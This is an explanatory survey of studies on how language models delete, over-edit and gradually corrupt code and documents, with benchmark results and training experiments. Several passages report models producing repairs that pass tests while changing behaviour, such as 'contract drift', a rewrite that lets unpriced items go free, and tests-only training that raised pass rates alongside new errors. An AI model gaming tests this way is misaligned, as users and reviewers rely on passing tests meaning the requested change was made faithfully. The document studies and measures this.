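Working alone, the largest model removed features most often. It got rid of the defects in 80% of its 125 runs, but did so while keeping the feature in only 45%. Warnings about deleted files almost completely stopped the two larger models from removing features. Wynter's company sells the software that gave these warnings.

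A general reluctance to delete is hard to reconcile with an agent that deletes a new feature in a third of its runs. But the code that models kept in SWE-bench Verified was an established part of the program, while the files they removed here belonged to a new change they had been told to check for faults.

There is still no separate count of over-deletion for markup and office files. In some Word tasks, Park and colleagues check the number of paragraphs or objects, which would catch an excess deletion, but their pass rates combine this check with all the others. Han and colleagues' no-damage score likewise covers all unwanted changes to a web page. The 15 models they tested correctly carried out an average of 19.6% of the steps that asked them to hide or delete something. Deletion wasn't unusually hard, since the results were similar for swapping elements (19.1%) and changing a theme (19.5%).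 The models often couldn't tell which element the user was pointing at.

Indirect evidence suggests that deletion is easier when the target has clear boundaries. Models in *NetlistBench* tended to do better at removing components than at attaching them. According to the paper, this is because a deletion often needs only a small change to text that is already explicit, whereas attaching a component requires the model to keep track of the whole circuit. SVG elements also have marked boundaries, which may be why deletion was one of the few edits that the early models tested by Nishina and Matsui could manage. Boundaries don't help if the target consists of several elements, as with the half-removed container in Reux and colleagues' drawings.

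Deletion can also damage a document gradually. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examines documents that models edit repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% of the damage by two Claude 4.6 models.

### Why models keep code they should remove

One proposed cause is a bias towards adding, which models may have picked up from human writing. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments showing that people tend to look for things to add and so miss better solutions that remove something. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in English than "subtract" and "less".

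Several models also tend to add rather than remove when solving puzzles. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked models how to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height with the fewest pieces. Adding one brick and removing one are equally good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. Uhler and colleagues found a stronger preference for adding in GPT-4 and GPT-4o than in people. When removing something took fewer steps than adding, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often.

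A preference for adding could help explain Guard-and-Go, since a bug report lets the model choose between adding and removing. It explains much less of CanItDelete, where the request already asks for a removal. An instruction that forbade additions made no clear difference there, which suggests that this preference wasn't the main cause.

Models also tend to change code whether or not it needs changing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers suggest that training causes this, because nearly all training tasks require a change. That would explain additions and excess deletions, but not why models leave old code in place.

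Training with tests may also teach models that removing code doesn't matter. Developers often train coding models by rewarding repairs that pass tests, and the 34 modified tasks show that a repair can pass such tests with or without the deletion. Deleting the code then earns no extra reward, and deleting the wrong line could break something. This explanation is plausible, but Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test it by training a model with their removal checks as part of the reward.

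Keeping old code can also be ordinary caution. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, and estimates that 74.5% of the instructions are never deleted. It suggests that maintainers forget why an instruction is there, so they leave it alone. They delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Similarly, a model repairing an unfamiliar project has the old code but often not the reason for it. Such caution would fit the most common form of Guard-and-Go, in which the old code still handles every case except the reported one.

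### Training a model to delete

If models delete badly because they have seen too few deletions, training them on more examples should help. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two versions of a small model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used the same collection of code for both, but gave one version an additional 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of its training text.

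| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: correct | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit (instructed edits to code) | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EDIT-Bench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

Incomplete deletion fell by 13.9 points, but only about half of that drop became correct edits. Over-deletion rose by 6.2 points, mainly because the trained model, like the GPT models, finished more deletions. It removed all the target code in 33.5% of tasks, up from 19.6%, and cut too much in about half of those cases both before and after the extra training. The examples therefore improved the model's ability to finish a deletion much more than its ability to avoid deleting too much.

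The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. Of the added examples, 2,821 were repairs involving several files of a project, which resemble SWE-bench tasks in other ways besides requiring deletion. The other version wasn't given an equal number of ordinary repairs instead, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at repairing projects. The team also trained each version only once, and a large model may respond differently to the examples than one this small.

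## Rewriting more than the request needs

Even a model that makes the requested change and deletes nothing of value may rewrite far more code than it had to. This function takes £5 off orders above £50:

```python
def total(cart):
    price = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    if price > 50:
        price = price - 5
    return price
```

The request is "orders of exactly £50 should get the discount too". The correct edit changes `>` to `>=`, but a model might return this:

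```python
def total(cart):
    if not cart:
        return 0
    subtotal = 0
    for item in cart:
        if item.price is not None:
            subtotal += item.price
    discount = 5 if subtotal >= 50 else 0
    return subtotal - discount
```

Both versions give the same total for any ordinary order. This is over-editing, because the code works but has changed more than it had to. It differs from over-deletion in that new lines do the job of the deleted ones.

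However, "works" often means only that the code passes its tests. If an item has no price, the correct version stops with an error, but the rewritten one skips the item and the customer gets it for free. A reviewer has to read eight new lines to notice this, instead of checking one added character.

### When a larger change is justified

Some requests need a large change, such as adding a feature or refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Some small requests also require related changes elsewhere in the file. A programmer who finds the same mistake in three places may reasonably fix all three, even if the bug report mentions only one.

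Researchers mostly study over-editing by planting small bugs in working code, so that they know how small the repair can be and avoid arguments about what the user wanted. The results show how models behave when a small repair is enough, but not how often everyday edits are too large.

### Measuring the excess

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, published in September 2026, Zhu, Lim and Kan used 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. They used software to plant one or two bugs in each function, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting a list index by one, and kept only functions that then failed their tests. The minimal repair, which undoes the planted bugs, changes a single token in half of the tasks and at most two lines in any task.

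Let *C* be the function with the bug, *G* the minimal repair and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit distance is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

Suppose the function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The minimal repair changes only that token, so its distance is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that fixes the token and adds 60 others makes 61 changes, and its version is 160 tokens long. Its distance is 61/160, or 0.38, so its excess over the minimal repair is 0.37.

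Zhu, Lim and Kan checked whether programmers agreed with this measure by showing three of them 100 pairs of successful repairs without saying which model wrote which. Most of the programmers found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases, and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The team also measured how much branching and nesting each repair added, but this matched the programmers' choices only about 70% of the time.

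A large excess doesn't always mean that a model over-edited. One annotator examined 100 successful repairs with a large excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One planted bug was an off-by-one error that a one-line change could fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both this repair and the one-line fix passed all five tests.

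The team gave the same function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed all five times, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require a large rewrite.

Rewrites this large are unusual. In a bigger set of 8,195 successful repairs by five models, 6.5% had an excess of 0.5 or more, and 32% were no larger than the minimal repair. Most of the others changed somewhat more than they had to.

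On the main benchmark, the models that fixed the most bugs also tended to make the smallest edits. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of tasks with an average excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 passed 80.8% with an excess of 0.299. Newer models don't always make smaller edits. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet's excess fell from 0.278 in version 3.5 to 0.101 in version 4.6, but OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4.1 (0.310) and GPT-5.5.

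### What the extra code does

Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 successful repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 into five categories. A repair can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of these repairs itself, and the last column excludes them.

| Category | What the model does | All 530 | Without GPT-5.5's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | Adds checks and fallbacks for input that the task doesn't mention | 64.2% | 53.0% |
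| Data-flow rewrite | Solves the task again in a different way | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Contract drift | Changes the output or other effects of the function | 34.7% | 29.7% |
| Feature accretion | Adds extras, such as a legend and grid on a plot | 23.6% | 30.0% |
| Dependency fallback | Adds backup data in case a resource is missing | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Defensive code ranks first mainly because of GPT-5.5, which added it in about 81% of its large rewrites. The other models more often solved the task again from scratch.

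Contract drift is the most worrying category because these repairs may fail outside the tests. In one case, the original function wrote each measurement of processor use to a file as a record on its own line, but GPT-5.5's version wrote all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but any program that reads the file line by line would break. The share of such repairs is uncertain because five models that independently labelled 500 repairs agreed least on this category, with a kappa of 0.40.

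Harder bugs didn't always lead to larger rewrites. The models fixed 87.4% of the bugs in which a slice (a selected stretch of a list) began or ended one place off, the highest rate among the kinds of bug the team singled out for heavy over-editing. But these bugs also led to the largest average excess, 0.353. The team suggests that models treat such an error as a sign that the code lacks proper checks.

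### Why tests miss it

Tests of a program's behaviour cannot detect a rewrite that leaves that behaviour unchanged. They can catch harmful extra changes only if they cover code that the request didn't mention.

In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) assessed code-editing benchmarks. They searched a list of 180 code benchmarks, plus EDIT-Bench by Chi and colleagues, for ones that cover general editing rather than just bug fixing, use instructions written by people, and check the result with tests. Only EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit qualified.

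| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems | 105 | 108 |
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file that the tests run | 100% | 40% |

In EDIT-Bench, 56% of the tests check only the edited code. In one problem, the model has to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly but also alter the network's other layers and still pass.

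The audit found that 59% of low-coverage test suites would miss changes outside the requested region. That percentage is of the 39 problems whose tests run less than three-quarters of the edited lines, so it represents about 23 of the 91 problems that the researchers could run. A model helped to judge what each suite covers. Some of the tests do protect existing code. When one problem asked for a new method for saving a table, 5 of 12 models removed the existing method for printing it, and none of the 12 passed.

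The audit also found faults that affect EDIT-Bench scores in general. All 40 models had failed the same 15 problems, 11 of them because of faults in the benchmark. For example, one test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the correct answer is 7. With 11 faulty problems out of 108, even a perfect editor would probably score only about 90%. More than 90% of the problems in the two benchmarks are in Python, and none are in TypeScript, the most-used language on the code-hosting site GitHub. Neither benchmark includes documentation changes or routine maintenance.

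*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) included an early measure of over-editing called "ExcessCode", the share of changed lines in successful edits that the tests never run. The tests run every line of the reference solution, so a new line that never runs is probably unnecessary. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.47. These are probably percentages, since some models scored above 1.

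However, this measure misses unnecessary code that the tests run. In the discount example, tests with ordinary orders would run seven of the eight new lines. Only `return 0`, which handles an empty cart, would count as excess. ExcessCode can therefore detect some defensive checks, but it misses most cases where a model solves the task again in a different way.

### Counting only the lines that were needed

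Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour with a different method in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They had models plant up to four bugs at a time in working programs, then measured which of the repairing model's edits were necessary. For each bug, software started with the correct program and replaced the reference fix with the model's edit at that point. If the program still passed its tests, the model had fixed that bug. The software then looked for the smallest part of the edit that still worked.

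Recall here is the share of bugs fixed, and precision is the share of edited lines that were needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while editing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. These measures are more lenient than comparing the text with a reference, because a different but equally local fix still counts.

The table shows results for single-line bugs and for a harder set of 484 tasks, with longer bugs and some code from real software projects. The instructions for both were to make minimal edits.

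| Model | Bugs | Passed tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | One line | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One line | 78.1% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | One line | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One line | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Longer | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Longer | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Longer | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |

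The four models tested on single-line bugs have almost the same pass rate, but their precision ranges from 40% to 72%. The scores are lower than they would be for typical planted bugs because the team removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly.

Memorization of published solutions is unlikely to be the main reason models rewrite whole programs. Chai and colleagues reworded the solutions before inserting bugs, which should make the originals harder to reproduce from memory, but precision rose by only about 3 points.

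When models could revise their repairs up to three times, with or without seeing the test results, they fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits usually stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a precision of only about 50%.

The team also inspected successful repairs that contained wasted edits. About two-thirds of the edits changed code that was already correct, and about 10% added redundant checks. In another 1.9% of cases, the apparently unnecessary change fixed a real bug that the reference solution had missed. Zhu, Lim and Kan found defensive code in only about 14% of successful repairs with an excess between 0 and 0.1, but it was much more common in the largest rewrites they studied.

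### Asking the model to keep the original code

The simplest remedy is to ask for a smaller change. Zhu, Lim and Kan ended their request with "Fix and complete my function", then repeated the test with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. They compared 50 settings, counting models with and without extended reasoning separately. Apart from the average, this table covers only models without extended reasoning.

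| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, asked to keep code | Excess, asked to keep code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
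| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The excess fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of the 50, by 2.3 points on average. The models could therefore make smaller edits without losing accuracy. The word "complete" may have caused some of the original excess, because it could suggest that the function is unfinished.

Stricter wording had a stronger effect on Qwen3-14B, the only model the team tested with several wordings. The added words cut its excess from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines cut it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%. A fixed limit suits these tasks because none needs more than two changed lines, but it would prevent larger repairs.

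Chai and colleagues also found that without an instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%.

The instruction can reduce accuracy. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a similar sentence to repair tasks in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Both models are old, and the same instruction made little difference to GPT-4's pass rate on Python repairs.

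### More reasoning and larger models

Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on over-editing. With the plain request, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess from 0.101 to 0.094 but raised GPT-5.4's from 0.327 to 0.395. GPT-5.5's excess stayed the same, although its repairs contained more branching and nesting.

Larger models didn't reliably make fewer unnecessary changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones generally fixed more bugs, but the score for excess editing rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

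This differs from Cassano and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models edit more precisely, though not all of their figures support it. With detailed instructions, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder-Instruct scored 0.36 for excess code, compared with 0.13 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

### Training on tests alone

Developers commonly train models by rewarding them for passing tests, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. If the score depends only on passing tests, a 60-line repair gets the same score as a one-line repair.

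Ke and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model in this way and another with a penalty for larger edits. The last column of the table counts only repairs that passed the tests and were no larger than the reference repair.

| Language | Training | Passed tests | Passed with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | None | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Python | Tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
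| Python | Tests and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Verilog | None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Verilog | Tests only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog | Tests and edit size | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at passing them but much more likely to over-edit. In one task, a function had to round numbers to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero, so that −14.5 becomes −15. The original code handled its input carefully but had two rounding operations swapped. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the function and introduced new errors, including rounding −14.5 to −14. The model trained with the penalty changed only the two faulty lines.

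Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, blame over-editing on training with tests alone, but their results are mixed. They trained three newer Qwen models on planted bugs. Precision on unseen tasks fell by between 2 and 7 points in all three, so tests alone clearly didn't teach these models to avoid unnecessary edits. But the average number of edited lines rose only for the largest model, from 7.4 to 7.9, and fell for the two smaller ones.

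### Training for smaller edits

Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using a reward that takes account of the excess *E*:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if the repair passes the tests,} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.05. One with an excess of 0.35 earns −0.25, which is worse than the −0.2 for a failed repair. The two rewards are equal at an excess of 0.3, and above that the model would earn more by leaving the bug in place than by fixing it with a large rewrite. This incentive is strange but does little harm when every bug has a tiny repair. The reward doesn't penalise the size of a necessary repair, because *E* counts only changes beyond the reference.

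The team compared this reward with three other training methods. In the table, "familiar" bugs are of the 14 kinds used in training, and "new" bugs are of 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`. The last column gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | What the model learns from | Passed, familiar | Excess, familiar | Passed, new | Excess, new | General test |
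|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The exact minimal repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | Its own three smallest passing repairs out of eight attempts | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparing its smallest and largest passing repairs | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward above | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

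The model that copied minimal repairs did extremely well on familiar bugs but fixed fewer than half of the new ones. It seems to have learned to reverse 14 particular kinds of mistake. It also lost almost half of its general programming ability. Its negative excess on new bugs covers only the repairs that passed, so it is less impressive than it looks.

Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of results. Direct preference optimisation fixed about as many new bugs, but with almost twice the excess editing and some loss of general ability. The gain from reinforcement learning was mostly a reduction in excess editing. In a separate comparison with one bug per program, it cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate rose only from 74.5% to 75.3%.

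Training also reduced unnecessary rewriting on real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include. The excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.105 to 0.074 for one with 14 billion. But the smaller model fixed only about 7% of these bugs and the larger one about 15%, both before and after training, so the evidence comes from few successful repairs.

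### Rewarding useful edits instead of small ones

Zhan and colleagues argue that penalizing size is the wrong incentive, because a small edit isn't necessarily correct. Their reward combines passing the tests with the precision and recall measures of Chai and colleagues, so each line that helps fix a bug raises the reward and other lines lower it. They compared this with the size penalty of Ke and colleagues. The last column shows how often each model left an already correct program unchanged when asked to fix it.

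| Model | Training | Passed tests | Precision | Lines edited | Correct code left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests and edit size | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests and useful edits | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
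| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests and edit size | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests and useful edits | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

The size penalty removed most of the excess. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it also reduces correct repairs, but this was true only of the smaller models. Compared with training on tests alone, the penalty lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-4B and by 4.6 points for a model with 9 billion parameters, but raised it by a point for the largest model. The reward for useful edits did better than the size penalty on every measure in the table, though the gap was small at 27 billion parameters.

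The trained 27-billion-parameter model was more precise than GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 86.1% of the tests with a precision of 61.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol also changed correct programs in 52% of cases and broke 9.3% of them. The request to fix the code implied that something was wrong with it, as did the outdated bug reports that Gloaguen and colleagues gave to agents.

The improvement was smaller on real projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model's successful repairs were on average 62% larger than the developers' own. Training on tests alone reduced this to 47%, and the reward for useful edits reduced it to 42%. The share of bugs the model fixed rose from 67.9% to 69.5% with tests alone and to 70.8% with the reward for useful edits. All of the training tasks were single-file programs with one-line bugs, so the model got no training in how large a repair to a whole project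 should be.

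## Content lost over a long series of edits

People often ask a model to edit the same file repeatedly, and each later edit starts from the model's own earlier output. Suppose the first edit to the shop page accidentally drops "Open daily" from the footer. The second edit starts from a page without that line, and nothing in the file shows that it ever existed. Or suppose the model mistakenly changes the Coffee price from £6 to £8. If the user later asks for a 10% increase on all prices, the model raises it to £8.80, and the mistake looks deliberate.

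A model that preserved 99% of a file in each edit would have preserved only about 82% of it after twenty edits, because the losses compound, as failure rates do in a long request.

In Orlanski's tests, coding agents wrote a program in stages. When an agent made an early wrong assumption about how the program should check its input or report its results, every later stage built on it. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document tasks, describes a related failure, in which agents complete each local edit but lose track of the document as a whole.

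### Making an edit and then undoing it

A long series of edits is hard to score because someone would have to write the correct file for every step. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, published in April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research avoid this work by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. In one example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original accounts, so software only has to compare the first file with the last.

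The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including Python, accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each one contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related documents that aren't needed for the edits. The model makes ten round trips, each consisting of an edit and its reversal, for a total of 20 edits. Each edit is a new session in which the model receives the current files and one instruction, and writes out the changed files in full.

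The scoring software for each field breaks a document into its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the text is missing, although the paper describes the losses as percentages of content.

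Under this method, a model can get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban, Schnabel and Neville had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the edits, and only part of it in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Nineteen models after twenty edits

The table shows the average scores for eight of the 19 models. The last column gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

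| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
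| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98 after twenty edits, the score at which the study considers a model ready to work unsupervised in a field. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields.

A model's score after one round trip predicts its final score poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead.

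Scores fell more on longer documents. In a separate test in five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after twenty edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 after twenty edits to documents of about 10,000 tokens. The gap was about 7 points after only two edits.

Models improved rapidly over the period the study covers. In the table, OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, 16 months later. All of these scores predate the current leading models.

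### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept 72% after ten round trips (0.968¹⁰), but it kept 80.9%. Every model in the table did better than a constant rate would predict. Damage accumulates, but each further edit adds less of it on average, so the paper's description of the errors as compounding doesn't mean that the loss speeds up.

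One likely reason is that some files are much more fragile than others. Suppose half of the files never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is 3.2%, the same as Gemini's. After ten round trips, the fragile files keep only 52% of their content, but the average is still 76% because the other half are intact.

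The loss also slows because the edits start to repeat. The benchmark has 2,125 reversible edits, about seven per environment, so a series of ten round trips usually repeats some of them. Gemini lost 16 points in the first six round trips and only 3 in the last four.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested the effect of repetition on four GPT models. When GPT-5.4 made and reversed the same edit ten times, it scored 87.1, compared with 66.9 for a mixture of edits on the same documents. The gap for the other three models was 18 to 23 points. The first attempt at an edit probably destroys most of the content that kind of edit tends to destroy, so repeats do less damage. The losses in the main test would probably have been larger if each document had gone through ten different edits.

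Over a series of 100 repeated edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.9 after the first 20 and to 58.7 by the end.

Studies of models repeatedly rewriting ordinary prose also find that damage sometimes builds up and sometimes levels off. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors accumulated when models repeatedly translated a text into another language and back, though stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrote its own output, distortion in how certain the text sounded grew in some cases and stabilised in others.

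### A few large failures

Most individual files deteriorate in sudden, large drops, even though the average score falls gradually. Laban, Schnabel and Neville call a round trip a critical failure if the score drops by at least 10 points. These failures account for 81% to 97% of the damage, depending on the model.

The next table shows how many series of edits had at least one critical failure, and how many points the average series lost to critical failures and to smaller ones. The losses add up to slightly more than the overall drop in score because a file's score sometimes rises again.

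| Model | Series with a critical failure | Points lost to critical failures | Points lost to smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

Every model loses between 3 and 8 points to smaller errors over the whole series, so nearly all of the difference between strong and weak models comes from critical failures. The comparison makes the weak models look slightly better than they are, because they soon have little content left to lose.

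About 62% of Gemini's series had no critical failure. The rest lost about 50 points each to such failures, sometimes in more than one round trip. Few files scored near Gemini's average of 80.9, because most came back nearly intact and a large minority badly damaged. A user who finds the first few edits correct could still lose a large part of the file in the next one.

In single round trips by GPT-5.2, tasks that reorganised a whole document, by splitting and merging files or sorting content into categories, scored lower than tasks that changed text in place, but the correlations were very weak. The number of different operations a task needed made a clearer difference. The average score was 94.0 for tasks that needed one operation and 82.6 for tasks that needed five.

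### Do stronger models delete less or corrupt more?

No task in DELEGATE-52 requires a model to remove anything permanently, so whatever is missing at the end is an unrequested deletion. Laban, Schnabel and Neville counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries to separate deletion from corruption, where content is still there but wrong. If a recipe goes from ten ingredients to eight and its score falls to 0.70, they attribute 0.20 of the loss to deletion and the other 0.10 to corruption. If the model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same, so they attribute the whole loss to corruption.

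Stronger models delete far less content than weaker ones but corrupt roughly as much. The paper concludes from the deletion shares given earlier that weaker models mainly delete, while the strongest mainly corrupt, but these are shares of very different totals. GPT-4o lost 85 points, of which about 60 would be deletion and 25 corruption. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 27, of which about 7 would be deletion and 20 corruption. These figures are rough because the shares come from only 38 of the 52 fields, and GPT-4o had deleted so much that there was little left to corrupt.

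The contrast was also weaker when the researchers labelled individual failures instead of measuring the damage. By this count, deletions made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. Weaker models may therefore differ from stronger ones more in how much they delete at once than in how often they delete.

Corruption is harder for a user to notice than deletion. For example, a user can see that a ledger is too short when a third of its entries are missing, but a ledger with altered amounts looks normal.

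### Tools that still rewrote the file

In the main test, models had to reproduce the whole document for every edit, so any part of it could change by accident. Laban, Schnabel and Neville therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. The tools lowered the models' scores by about 6 points on average.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tasks edited only by code | Tasks edited only by writing files |
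|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |

The models usually wrote out whole files, so the main risk of the original method remained. Each edit took about 8 to 12 tool calls, so the models also had to process two to five times as much text, and models tend to perform worse with long inputs. Code was of limited use because the researchers had excluded tasks that a short program could do alone.

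Tools gave models an advantage by letting them leave the irrelevant documents unopened. When GPT-5.4 worked without tools, removing those documents raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. The tools themselves may therefore have lowered scores by more than 6 points.

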